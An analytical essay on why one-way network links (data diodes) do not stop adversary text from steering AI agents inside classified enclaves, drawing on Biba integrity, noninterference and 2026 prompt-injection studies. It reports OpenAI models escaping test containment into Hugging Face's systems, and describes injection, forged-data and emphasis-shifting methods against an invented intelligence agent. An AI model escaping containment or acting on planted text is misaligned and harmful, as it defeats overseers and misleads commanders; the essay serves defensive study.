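# Why one-way network isolation does not stop semantic influence on an AI agent's outputs

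## One-way links, AI agents and an example enclave

A data diode, or one-way link, is a network connection whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Military and intelligence agencies use these links to bring outside material into classified networks without letting data out over the same link. Power plant operators often point the link the other way, so that readings can leave the plant but no commands can enter it. In both cases the hardware enforces the direction, so an attacker who compromises the software still cannot reverse the flow.

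Large language models now also run on classified networks, where they process the meaning of incoming documents. An adversary who gets a document across an inward link receives no reply over that link, but the document may still change what the model reports or the requests it sends to other software.

### How the link works

Ordinary fibre-optic equipment has a light path for each direction, with a transmitter and a receiver at both ends. An optical diode keeps the transmitter on the sending side and the receiver on the protected side, and removes the return path. Story and den Besten (2026), in *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, built one for about $70 from a fibre splitter and two converters, which turn electrical network signals into light. The splitter sends half of the divided light to the receiving converter and loops the rest back to the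 sender's input port, because the sending converter cannot complete its start-up negotiation or send data without incoming light. They covered the receiving converter's transmit port with electrical tape. Software on the protected side, hostile or not, has no light path out through that device. Commercial diodes use the same principle, and some cost more than $100,000.

Without a return path, the two computers also lose the two-way exchange that most network traffic depends on. In an ordinary file transfer, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived and the sender repeats what has not. No acknowledgement can cross back over a diode, so the sender uses UDP, a protocol that sends packets without waiting for an answer. Even the routine lookup of another computer's hardware address fails, and Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand. Software can reduce packet loss by sending more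 slowly, or make up for it by sending everything more than once or adding spare data from which the receiver can rebuild the gaps. In Story and den Besten's tests, a basic transfer tool without such protections completed 93.89% of its transfers, and nearly all the packet loss they measured came from receiving programs that took in data too slowly. Neither an honest sender nor an adversary whose text is in the file can learn from the link whether the file arrived.

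A firewall also restricts traffic, but with software rules. It normally lets replies return on the connections it permits, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it may be able to rewrite the rules. An air gap is physical separation with no permanent connection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), guidance for owners of sensitive networks, allows data to cross an air gap either on removable media, such as a USB drive, or through an approved transfer system.

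A guard, by contrast, inspects content. It sits between two networks and passes on a message or file only if it meets set rules about, for example, the sender, the security label, the file format or the presence of known malware. The first guards date from the late 1970s and checked what left classified systems; one sent outgoing email to a human reviewer. Later guards also check imports. The rules concern a document's form much more than the truth of its claims.

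Owners usually combine these devices. The Directorate calls the combination a cross domain solution, typically a diode with filtering components on either side, and its guidance treats a diode with no further checks as inadequate. In the same guidance, an "enclave" is a network that one authority runs under one security policy inside a larger secure network. A diode protects either secrecy or trustworthiness, depending on the direction in which it points, and formal security models define this distinction precisely.

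### Agents, context and prompt injection

An AI agent is a language model with software around it that lets its output have effects. The War on the Rocks article *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* lists the surrounding parts as "tools, memory, planning loops". The model is a large set of learned numbers that takes in text and produces a continuation.

In rough outline, the software assembles a text containing the operator's standing instructions, the current task and the material to work on. The model responds with either prose or a tool request, a structured call that names a tool and its settings. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the model produces a final answer.

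At each step, the model has only its training and that one assembled text, its context, to work from. The operator's instructions and a stranger's document both reach it as strings of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes language. Developers label the parts and train their models to give the operator's words priority over words inside a document. Training can make this tendency strong, but nothing enforces it the way the missing light path enforces a diode's direction. An ordinary mail program can display a message ordering it to delete files without acting on it, because the program only puts the letters on a screen, but an agent has to work out what the message means to do its job.

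Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in material that a model will read, so that the model acts on it as an instruction. The injection is indirect when the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a report that the agent later reads while working, rather than addressing the model directly. Greshake and colleagues described indirect injection in 2023.

A recent experiment suggests how little such an attacker needs to know. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a personal assistant, running on OpenAI's GPT-5, that recommended one of three options to its user in tasks ranging from shopping and travel to software and office decisions. The attacker provided one of the options and controlled only some text attached to it. It fixed this text in advance, knew nothing about the user, and changed none of the public facts about the options. The assistant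 read the text together with the user's private notes, and another model, playing the user, decided whether to accept its recommendation. Compared with neutral text in the same place, the injected directions raised the rate at which users authorised the attacker's option by 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments, each averaged over six simulated users.

These figures do not carry over to an intelligence cell, because GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, the users were simulated, and the researchers left out options that clearly clashed with a user's core requirements. The study is relevant here because the attacker wrote generic directions once, and the agent did the tailoring itself, using private information that the attacker never saw.

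### Commercial models on classified networks

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, announced in May 2026 that commercial AI companies would deploy their models on its classified networks. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists eight companies: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's labels for its classified computing environments.

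Anthropic is not on the list, although its models were already deeply integrated into the military's systems. The company had insisted on contract terms against certain uses in mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the department rejected them. By September, about 90% of the work done with Anthropic's models had moved to other vendors, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who expected the rest to follow that month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). This included everything on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's command-and-control software. All US combatant commands use Maven to analyse intelligence and operations data, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

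Agent Network goes beyond answering questions by using agents that watch continuously. The Department of War unveiled the project on 25 June 2026, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that constantly scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department adds that the network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, a department official who works on intelligence security, but not on this project, expressed concern about agents in general, saying that keeping track of how each one performs is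 a major challenge.

The project builds on software from Palantir and from Lumbra, a start-up founded in 2025 by a former CIA officer and a former special forces officer. Lumbra raised $25 million in November 2026. *Lumbra gets $25M in backing to help intelligence community deploy reliable AI* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company's agents already run on a top-secret defence network under a separate contract with an intelligence agency. Lumbra's platform traces each claim an agent makes to its source data, so that an expert can check the claim before anyone makes a decision. That would help an analyst who already doubts a report, but it does less for one who finds the claim in the source and has no reason to suspect whoever wrote it.

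Neither of the department's announcements describes how outside documents reach the models, but the agents need some to follow events. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* reports that the Pentagon's two main classified networks, SIPRNet and the top-secret JWICS, are air-gapped. Outside material therefore has to come in on removable media or through a controlled transfer system. Diodes are a standard component of such systems.

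### The example enclave

The following example is invented. An intelligence cell runs an agent inside an enclave whose only network connection to the outside is an inward diode. About 200 documents cross it each day, including press articles, social media posts and reports from partner organisations. A guard in front of the diode checks senders and file formats and scans for malware. The adversary has written a few of the 200 documents, which pass the guard because they are clean files in permitted formats.

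The agent reads the day's documents and writes a threat report for the cell's commander that ends with a recommendation of either "escalate" or "no action". It can also request two tools. One sends a surveillance drone to watch a different place. The other blocks a network address, so that the cell's computers and those of the units it supports stop exchanging traffic with that address.

Most of these parts have counterparts in use or in development. During Trojan Footprint 26, a special operations exercise in Europe, US planners used agents from the company Danti to work through unclassified news feeds, open-source data and commercial imagery, according to the company's own account in ExecutiveBiz's *Danti Launches New Version of Agentic Intelligence Platform*. An adversary can plant text in news feeds. The second tool's counterpart is Project Griffin, which MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command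 Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* describes as an Army effort to develop agents that detect malicious activity on its networks and respond to it autonomously. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that a human still checks all the work of the command's current agents, and that the command decides day by day which tasks they may do alone.

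Suppose the adversary plans to move vehicles along a certain road on Thursday. It wants that morning's report to end in "no action", or the drone to be somewhere else. It has no access to the enclave and will see neither the report nor the drone's orders. The argument that it may still succeed has four premises.

1. *Adversary text gets in.* The diode is there to admit outside documents, and part of the outside world is the adversary's to write. The premise would fail if the cell accepted only material that no adversary could have written or altered, but a cell with that rule would have to give up most of its press and social media reading.

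2. *The agent's outputs depend on what it reads.* An agent that wrote the same report whatever came in would be useless, so some dependence is certain. How far a few documents among 200 can move the report, and whether they can move it in a direction the adversary has chosen, is a matter for experiment. The proportion alone settles little, since on a given day perhaps only five of the 200 mention the road at all.

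3. *People or machines act on those outputs.* The commander reads the recommendation, and the drone's control software carries out the request. A commander who had staff reread all 200 documents before every decision would break this link in the chain, and would also lose the time that the agent was there to save.

4. *The attacker can gain from this without hearing back.* If the drone is elsewhere on Thursday, the vehicles pass unseen, and the adversary has what it wanted even though no packet ever left the enclave. The one-way link does make a difference at this point, because it withholds the replies from which an adversary could learn which of its documents had worked and improve the next one.

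## What a one-way link guarantees and what it leaves open

An inward diode protects confidentiality by keeping the enclave's secrets from people who are not cleared for them. It does much less to protect integrity, a separate property which means that less trusted sources cannot corrupt more trusted data or decisions, including the enclave's conclusions. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, illustrates the difference with a missile, where confidentiality stops the enemy from learning the target coordinates and integrity stops the enemy from altering them.

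### The Bell-LaPadula and Biba models

The standard model of confidentiality comes from the MITRE Corporation, a research organisation that works for the US government. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, published its first results, and many versions followed. Sandhu reduces the model to two rules. Every file and every running program has a label, such as Unclassified, Secret or Top Secret. Writing λ for the level of a label:

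- a program *s* may read a file *o* only if λ(*s*) ≥ λ(*o*);
- a program *s* may write to a file *o* only if λ(*s*) ≤ λ(*o*).

The writing rule exists because a trustworthy user may run an untrustworthy program. In Sandhu's example, a cleared user works with a text editor supplied by an uncleared colleague, and the editor copies a secret file, without the user's knowledge, to a place where the colleague can read it. The writing rule blocks the copy. With both rules in force, information in files can only move up in level, even if every program at the Secret level is hostile.

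The same rules let an Unclassified program write into a Secret file that it cannot read. Sandhu calls this "curious" because the program could damage Secret data. Some versions of the model let a program write only at its own level. An inward diode exists to allow this kind of write, so people outside can add data to the enclave without seeing anything it holds.

Kenneth Biba dealt with the damage in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a MITRE report for the US Air Force. He gave files and programs a further label, for integrity, which reflects how much harm sabotage of the information could do. One of his examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many people may read it, but in a national emergency the logistics programs depend on its being right. Writing ω for the integrity level, Biba's strict policy turns both rules round:

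- a program *s* may read a file *o* only if ω(*s*) ≤ ω(*o*);
- a program *s* may write to a file *o* only if ω(*s*) ≥ ω(*o*).

A program may also call on another program only if the other's integrity level is no higher than its own.

The writing rule prevents direct sabotage, in which a less trusted program overwrites more trusted data. The reading rule prevents indirect sabotage, in which a trusted program does the damage itself after reading bad data. Biba compares the first to a knife attack and the second to poison hidden in food. His list of external threats includes "the supplying of false data".

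Suppose program *s*₁ reads file *o*₁ and writes file *o*₂, which program *s*₂ reads, and so on. Together the rules require ω(*o*ᵢ₊₁) ≤ ω(*s*ᵢ) ≤ ω(*o*ᵢ) at every step, so the last file in the chain cannot have a higher integrity level than the first. In the example enclave, the chain runs from a press article through the agent to the threat report. If the article has a low integrity level, the report must have one too, and a commander who moves a drone based on the report trusts it more than the policy allows.

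Biba knew that the strict policy puts many files out of a program's reach, and he described two alternatives. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted file it has read. He found this behaviour "rather disagreeable", because a program can lose the right to modify files it needs for its work and can regain it only by restarting. The ring policy keeps every integrity level fixed and also lets a program read anything, but forbids it to write to files at a higher level. The program has to check what it reads, and someone has to verify that it does so properly. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, the ring policy assumes that programs process their inputs correctly.

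An enclave whose agent reads press articles and then writes reports that people act on is in effect running the ring policy without the verification. Biba had in mind conventional programs, whose text an examiner can check against a specification. A language model's resistance to a misleading document is a trained tendency, for which no comparable proof exists.

### Inward and outward links

The two models call for diodes that point in opposite directions.

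| What the owner must protect | May the protected network read from outside? | May it write to the outside? | Diode that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets (Bell-LaPadula) | Yes | No | Inward |
| Soundness of data and control (Biba) | No | Yes | Outward |

With an inward diode, the outside network has the low secrecy level and the enclave has the high one. Bell-LaPadula forbids the enclave to write to the outside, and the diode makes this physically impossible over the link because it has no outward light path. However, the diode is designed to let documents in, and each arrival breaks Biba's reading rule because the agent, whose reports people rely on, reads material of lower integrity than its own level.

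A dam operator has the opposite problem, because people downstream need to know how much water the dam is releasing, but nobody outside should be able to control the floodgates. An outward diode, like the ones at power plants, meets both needs and follows Biba's rules. Story and den Besten note that US nuclear regulations mention diodes often. If the readings were secret, an outward diode would be the wrong device because it would continuously send them out.

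One-way links that protect confidentiality are easy to confuse with those that protect integrity, because the hardware is identical and so, in a sense, is the mathematics. Sandhu shows that if low integrity goes at the top of the scale instead of the bottom, Biba's rules become Bell-LaPadula's, so a system that can enforce one model can enforce the other after relabelling. The labels mean different things, but everyday vocabulary hides the difference. In Australian guidance, the more trusted network is called the "high side" and is expected to have both higher confidentiality and higher integrity, although the guidance adds that this relationship may differ where integrity matters most. *Diodes*, a section of the security manual published by New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the Government Communications Security Bureau, gives the purpose of diodes as "to protect the higher classified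 system", without naming the property they protect.

Vendors' descriptions can mislead in the same way. OPSWAT, which sells diodes, says its outward link keeps critical systems "physically isolated from inbound threats". That is true of traffic at a power plant, but someone who remembers the phrase may buy an inward diode, which is designed to let data in.

Sandhu shows that if an owner applies both models using one label for secrecy and integrity, a program can read and write only at its own level, so nothing moves between levels. Separate labels allow more, but they don't solve the problem in the example enclave. A press article has low secrecy and low integrity, so a high-integrity agent may not read it. A low-integrity agent may read it, but may not then write a high-integrity report or call high-integrity software to move the drone.

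Some sites install two diodes pointing in opposite directions, each with its own filters, which the Australian guidance describes as a common way to build a two-way transfer system. Each diode still allows traffic in only one direction, but whether secrets leave the site depends on the filters around the outward link. The example enclave has only an inward link.

### Noninterference

The label rules govern who may read and write which file, but they don't cover routes that involve no file. Sandhu describes one such route, called a covert channel, in which a Secret program takes up so much of a computer's memory that an Unclassified program on the same machine can't get the memory it requests. By repeatedly taking memory and giving it back, the Secret program can send the Unclassified program a message without either program breaking a Bell-LaPadula rule.

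Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, proposed a condition that concerns only what users can observe. They model a system as a machine with an internal state. Users issue commands, each command may change the state, and each user sees an output that depends on the state. Let *w* be any sequence of commands with the users who issued them, and let see(*w*, *v*) be what user *v* sees after the machine has run it. Now take a group of users *G* and strike all of their commands out of *w*, leaving *w*∖*G*. Group *G* does not interfere with group *G*′ if

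see(*w*, *v*) = see(*w*∖*G*, *v*) for every sequence *w* and every user *v* in *G*′.

Under this condition, the members of *G*′ see exactly what they would have seen if *G* had done nothing. The condition also applies to sets of commands, such as those that create, change or delete a file. If those commands do not interfere with a certain user and the file did not exist at the start, the system will always report to that user that the file does not exist, even if someone has since created it.

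SRI, the research institute where both authors worked, reports that the theory has served as a formal basis for military multilevel security. In that use, *G* is the group with access to secrets and *G*′ is the group without it. The definition also allows the groups to be swapped, which turns a secrecy condition into an integrity condition.

For the enclave, let *u* be the untrusted input, here the day's 200 outside documents. Let *t* be the trusted input: the commander's instructions, the cell's classified files and the data from its own sensors. Write *V*(*u*, *t*) for everything visible on the outside of the link, and *R*(*u*, *t*) for the enclave's outputs, meaning the report, the recommendation and any tool requests. The two versions are then:

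- Confidentiality: *V*(*u*, *t*) = *V*(*u*, *t*′) for every *u*, *t* and *t*′.
- Integrity: *R*(*u*, *t*) = *R*(*u*′, *t*) for every *u*, *u*′ and *t*.

Goguen and Meseguer delete inputs, whereas these conditions swap one input for another. The difference doesn't matter as long as an empty input is allowed, because if every input gives the same result as the empty one, all inputs give the same result.

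An inward diode secures the confidentiality condition for its own link. No light comes back, so what is visible at the outer end depends on what the sender put in and not on *t*. The integrity condition fails for any enclave that makes use of its reading, and the proof takes two lines:

1. If the outputs carry information about *u*, then for some *t* there are two inputs *u* and *u*′ with *R*(*u*, *t*) ≠ *R*(*u*′, *t*).
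2. The integrity condition requires *R*(*u*, *t*) = *R*(*u*′, *t*) for that same *t*, so the enclave does not satisfy it.

A language model may give different answers on two runs with the same input. In that case *R* stands for the probabilities of the possible outputs, and the proof is unchanged.

The table shows the example enclave on the morning of the adversary's convoy. In every case, three genuine press reports mention fuel trucks gathering near the road. The cases differ in whether the adversary has added two false reports that the road is closed for repairs, and in whether the cell holds an intercepted radio order to move vehicles. The recommendations are invented, but they are what a sensible reader might conclude from each set of evidence.

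| Outside documents (*u*) | Cell's own evidence (*t*) | Visible outside the link | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three honest reports | No intercept | Documents sent, no reply | Escalate |
| Three honest and two false reports | No intercept | Documents sent, no reply | No action |
| Three honest reports | Intercepted order | Documents sent, no reply | Escalate |
| Three honest and two false reports | Intercepted order | Documents sent, no reply | Escalate |

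For confidentiality, the documents stay fixed and the cell's own evidence changes. An observer at the outer end of the link sees the same thing whether or not the cell has the intercept. For integrity, the cell's evidence stays fixed and the documents change. With the intercept, the two false reports make no difference. Without it, they change the output from "escalate" to "no action". The condition must hold for every *t*, so this one failing pair is enough to break it.

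The proof is short because the integrity condition is so strict. If a newspaper honestly corrects a place name and the correction changes the report, the enclave fails the condition even though no adversary is involved. The proof establishes only that the outputs depend on outside text, not that an adversary can control how they change.

The owner can still apply noninterference to some outputs, since the condition can hold for one output and fail for another. If requests to block a network address depended only on *t*, no outside document could cause one, even though the threat report still drew on all 200. Goguen and Meseguer also describe a policy under which two groups can affect each other only through a named set of commands, which they call a channel. If the diode really is the only way in, the cell has something similar, because outsiders can affect the enclave only through what they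 send over the link. The cell can count, store and revisit those documents, which is much more than it could do with an open internet connection.

### What the diode takes away from an attacker

An intruder on an ordinary network usually works through a hostile program inside it, which contacts the intruder's server, receives an order, carries it out and sends back the result. The intruder uses that result to choose the next order. An inward diode blocks all outgoing data, which removes the interactive remote control that most long intrusions depend on. More orders can still arrive hidden in later files if a hostile program is already inside to look for them, but the intruder has to write them without knowing whether the earlier ones worked.

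The diode also prevents data theft over the link, because there is no light path out of the enclave. This holds however badly the enclave's software has failed, and even if an agent inside is following hostile instructions. Filters cannot guarantee this because, according to the Australian guidance, there are effectively unlimited ways to hide data inside other data. A transfer system that handles complex files can therefore narrow a hidden channel but is unlikely to close it.

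Finally, because the link carries no replies, an adversary cannot probe the agent by sending ten versions of a document over it and keeping the one that gets the best response. The example enclave has a small gap because its guard sits in front of the diode. If the guard tells senders when it rejects a file, an adversary can learn which formats pass. Under the Australian guidance, failed transfers should give the sender no security-related feedback. Even if the guard did send rejection notices, they would not reveal how the agent interpreted a file that got through. An adversary can still learn something outside the link by seeing the drone fly somewhere else.

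A diode carries malicious files inward as readily as any others. Malicious files could wipe disks or stop the agent from working without sending anything back. The Australian guidance lists such attacks, on the integrity and availability of the protected network, among the main threats to a transfer system.

### The case for diodes, and what the agencies claim

Governments consider these benefits worth considerable expense and effort. GCSB requires a "high assurance" diode on any one-way gateway between a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret network and another network at the same level or below. For a Restricted network, a diode that has passed a less demanding evaluation is enough. Story and den Besten give another, increasingly pressing reason to use diodes. AI is speeding up the discovery of unknown software flaws, but a software flaw cannot add a transmitter to hardware that has only a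 receiver.

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal security tests bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). In *How Data Diodes Could Have Stopped the OpenAI–Hugging Face AI Breakout*, written for the diode vendor OPSWAT, Dutta argues that the containment failed because it consisted of software rules, which have exceptions and flaws. Dutta proposes a test environment with no physical path out. Approved software packages and copies of data would enter through a one-way link, and the original data would stay in a separate protected zone that the models could not reach. According to Dutta, this arrangement would have blocked the attack at every stage.

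Dutta is a marketing manager at a company that sells diodes, but is right on the central point that models with no physical route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face over it. Dutta's claim about "every stage" is harder to accept, because part of the intrusion took place inside OpenAI's own infrastructure, and what a diode could have done there depends on where it was placed. The containment in Dutta's design also comes mostly from the isolation. Cutting every cable would have contained the models equally well, and the diode adds a way to keep bringing data in after the cables are gone. This matters because, without such a route, people tend to find careless ways of getting data into an isolated system.

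The danger in the July escape was also different: models could get out. In the example enclave, the model stays inside and does its job, and the adversary only needs it to read the adversary's documents. A diode that would have contained OpenAI's models would still have let in the two false reports about the road.

Someone who works with these systems may object that this argument attacks a claim nobody made, and judging by the official texts, the objection is largely correct. GCSB claims only that diodes make it "much more difficult" for an attacker to use the same path both to attack and to get information out, because incoming and outgoing data need separate paths. This claim about the return path is true. GCSB's manual also refers readers to further rules on data transfer and import, and says that agencies should monitor the volume of data crossing the link, because a sudden change may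 be a sign of malicious activity.

The Australian guidance is blunter, listing as a common misconception the belief that a cross domain solution, meaning the whole assembly of diode and filters, is "sufficient protection in isolation". It also warns that a permanent connection into an air-gapped network, without thorough enforcement around it, is likely to undermine the air gap's benefits. Neither agency says that a diode keeps an adversary from influencing what people inside the network conclude.

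Even when nothing can get out over a link, someone outside can still steer what happens inside. The official texts do not claim otherwise, but the extra checks they ask for would do little to prevent this. Monitoring the volume will not pick out two short articles among 200 documents, and a malware scan will pass them as clean files. The Australian guidance also recommends converting incoming files to another format, which can destroy hidden code, but the result is meant to be "semantically equivalent" to the original, so even a perfect conversion would preserve the adversary's meaning.

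Checks on where data came from would do more. They could exclude a message forged to look as if it came from a partner organisation, but they would still let through a false story that a genuine news site published in good faith.

The guidance says that a security policy must consider the meaning of information as well as its format, but it defines integrity as the assurance that information and systems are "not modified without authorisation". The two false reports arrive through the approved link in an approved format, and the agent reads them because reading is its task. Nobody has altered a file or program without permission, so by that definition the enclave's integrity is intact when its report says "no action". The guidance's most relevant recommendation is that the people using the protected network should know when data has come from outside and may be unsafe.

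## What semantic influence is

In the example enclave, the report can end in "no action" on the morning of the convoy even though every program has run as its makers intended. Martin Libicki (1995), in *What Is Information Warfare?*, an essay for the US National Defense University, called this kind of failure a semantic attack. Unlike a hacked system, which stops working, a system under semantic attack keeps running and appears to work correctly, but gives "answers at variance with reality". The attack fails if the owner notices that the answers are wrong.

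Libicki's examples were hypothetical. In one, someone fools a nuclear plant's seismic sensors, and the plant shuts down for an earthquake that never happened. In another, someone sends false reports to a medical server that polls doctors and recomputes which drugs work. Few such systems existed in 1995, and Libicki expected that by the time more did, designers would have added safeguards, including enough human oversight to catch data that a person would recognize as phony.

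Later in the decade, in *The Future of Information Security*, Libicki was more concerned. He pointed out that a reader who is told to take a long walk off a short pier will ignore the advice, because the writer has no authority and the act is absurd. The same reader may well accept a mistaken but plausible claim from a recognised expert. Libicki forecast that computers able to understand meaning would have the same weakness. One system he imagined judges the security of a village from aerial images, telephone activity, police reports and gossip on electronic bulletin boards, which is close to what the cell's agent does.

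In 2000 the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, in *The Third Wave of Network Attacks*, brought the idea to a wider audience. He divided attacks into three types, a division he credited to Libicki's *The Mesh and the Net* (1994):

- physical attacks, on computers, wires and electronics;
- syntactic attacks, on the operating logic of computers and networks, such as those that use software flaws;
- semantic attacks, on the way "we, as humans, assign meaning to content".

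His main example was a forged email reporting that the chief executive of Emulex had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. A press-release service published it without checking it, and the share price fell from $113 to $43 before anyone exposed the hoax.

Schneier's definition refers to a human reader. He added that computers are easier to fool because they cannot ask for corroboration, and he noted that the people who lost most on Emulex had preprogrammed sell orders. But those orders reacted to a price, and people had read the news. In the enclave, the agent reads the 200 documents and the commander reads the agent's report, so a document can change the report even if no person reads that document. Semantic influence here covers both human readers and AI agents. It means changing what a system concludes or requests through the meaning of what it reads, without breaking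 its software.

### Influence as a difference

Let *y* be the output that the adversary wants, *a* the adversary's text, and *h* a harmless text in the same place. The model, the other documents and the cell's own evidence stay the same. Then

influence on *y* = P(*y* | *a*) − P(*y* | *h*).

The formula uses probabilities because the agent's answer can vary from run to run. A negative value means that the text backfired.

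Suppose the cell tests its agent on two mornings. It runs the agent 100 times with the two false reports about the road and 100 times with two harmless articles. These figures are invented.

| Morning | "No action" with the false reports | "No action" with harmless articles | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, no sign of vehicles | 95 of 100 | 91 of 100 | 4 points |
| Convoy, fuel trucks near the road | 58 of 100 | 12 of 100 | 46 points |

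The attack does almost nothing on the quiet morning, although the first column of results alone makes it look most effective then. The agent was very likely to write "no action" anyway, so the influence could not have exceeded 9 points whatever the adversary wrote. The measured influence of 4 points may be luck, since the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points with 100 runs on each side. On the convoy morning the standard error is about 5.9 points, which leaves no serious doubt that the influence of 46 points is real.

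Real experiments show the same gap between raw rates and influence. In the shopping and travel study by Wang and colleagues, simulated users authorised the attacker's option in 86.9% of episodes in one test environment and 60.6% in another. With neutral text, the rates were 9.5% and 27.0%. Subtracting these gives influences of 77.4 and 33.6 points, a difference of about 44 points, compared with about 26 between the raw rates.

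The result depends heavily on the choice of *h*, because models react to almost any change in their input. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1 919 medical questions and swapped the patient's gender. The model changed 14.9% of its answers, but rewording a single sentence changed 14.1%, so the first figure alone is not evidence of gender bias. They recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that alters about as much text. Similarly, in the security benchmark tested in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), replacing neutral names with threatening ones cut the attack success rate on GPT-5-mini from 32.02% to 21.02%. A matched set of neutral replacements cut it by 8.54 points, so the threatening meaning accounts for only about 2.5 of the 11 points.

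For the enclave, a good *h* would be an article of similar length, from the same outlet and about the same region, that makes no claim about the road. Leaving the slot empty would mix in the effect of having two more documents. Using an accurate article that reports the road is open would instead measure how much the agent loses by reading a lie rather than the truth.

### Obeyed instructions, believed falsehoods and shifted emphasis

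A difference of 46 points shows that the text mattered, but it leaves open how. There are at least three ways.

The agent may obey an instruction. Somewhere in an article, the adversary tells the agent what to conclude, and the agent complies as if the commander had asked. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, express this as a near-equality. Write *I* for the operator's instructions, *T* for trusted data, such as the sender's address that the mail service fills in, *U* for untrusted data, such as the body of an email, and *A* for the attacker's text. The attack has worked when

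model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*).

The attacker wrote only in the email body, but the output is nearly the same as if they had added a line to the operator's instructions.

The agent may instead believe a false statement. The two reports about road repairs give no orders, so the agent carries on with the commander's task, but it gets the task wrong because it believes something false. Choi and colleagues study one variety of this, in which the false belief is about who wrote the text. The agent mistakes the attacker's text for trusted data, so the right-hand side becomes model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*). In their example, the model mistakes part of an email's body for a second email from someone the user knows.

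The adversary may also change what the report includes or emphasises by publishing several accurate, detailed articles about military activity in another valley. The agent has one page to summarise 200 documents, so it leads with the other valley and gives the fuel trucks half a line near the end, which a busy commander may never reach.

Strictly, only the obeyed instruction is prompt injection, but usage varies. Choi and colleagues also count their forged data as indirect prompt injection. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that doesn't depend on how the text is worded. It counts planted content as an attack when it is meant to influence a decision that the content's source has no authority to determine.

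Zhang and colleagues use a refund as their running example. The platform's order record authorises $899.99, and the buyer wants $1,074.99. The buyer can demand the larger sum. The buyer can also claim that policy adds a $175 repair cost, warn that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, say that the system cannot process less, say that the displayed figure leaves out a repair allowance, or state that $1,074.99 is the authorised total. All six lead to the same overpayment, and most are not phrased as orders. If the user had asked only for the buyer's stated reason, however, the buyer would be the proper source for that answer, and Zhang and colleagues would call a lie about the damage misinformation.

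That boundary makes sense in a marketplace but fits an intelligence cell less well. The cell reads local news partly to learn about local roads, so a false closure notice there would count as misinformation. The related test in the benchmark *MetaPI* (2026) is whether a document's author could have produced the same outcome by changing something under their own control. A job candidate cannot approve their own hire, so a document claiming that the personnel department has already done so is an attack. But an adversary could honestly bring about "no action" by leaving its vehicles parked, so the test has the strange result that a lie about its own convoy would not be an attack. Both benchmarks assume that people may speak for their own affairs, but an intelligence cell exists largely because adversaries lie about theirs.

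The strict sense is more useful here because it covers influence that would remain even if prompt injection were solved. A model that never acted on instructions inside documents would still have the job of working out from them whether the road is open. If it would write "escalate" after reading that the road is open and "no action" after reading that it is closed, whoever supplies the reports can change the answer without giving any instruction. Software that deleted every command from the 200 documents would not remove the sentence "the road is closed for repairs."

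Shifted emphasis survives for a similar reason. The model needs some basis for choosing what to include, such as how many documents mention an event or how detailed they are, and someone who writes documents can supply more of both. In tests by Choi and colleagues, instruction attacks almost never got past the strongest defences aimed at instructions, but forged data succeeded up to half the time.

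In practice, the three can mix. Wang and colleagues left every fact about the options unchanged but planted directions that the assistant followed, which changed its selection. The assistant obeyed an instruction, and the result was a shift in emphasis. The distinction also affects how success is measured. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) counts a hijacking as successful if the agent does anything unauthorised, and an attempt to mislead as successful if the figure the agent reports comes within 10% of the target. In *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), which tested the older model GPT-4o-mini with text planted in security logs, blunt commands to override the task were ineffective, and summaries were much easier to corrupt than classifications.

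### What semantic influence is not

In semantic influence, the code runs as written, whereas a software exploit makes a program do something its code should not allow. The forged emails of Choi and colleagues come close to being an exploit because they imitate the punctuation that separates data fields. In SQL injection, an older attack that inserts commands into a database query, the punctuation has to be exactly right, and the database software then runs the attacker's command. With the forged emails, the mail software correctly treats the characters as plain text and only the model misreads them, so the mail software has no fault to fix.

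Semantic influence acts through information that comes in to the agent, and it needs no cooperating insider or hostile program. Covert channels and data theft, by contrast, both involve information reaching someone who should not have it, and a covert channel also needs an insider or program of that kind.

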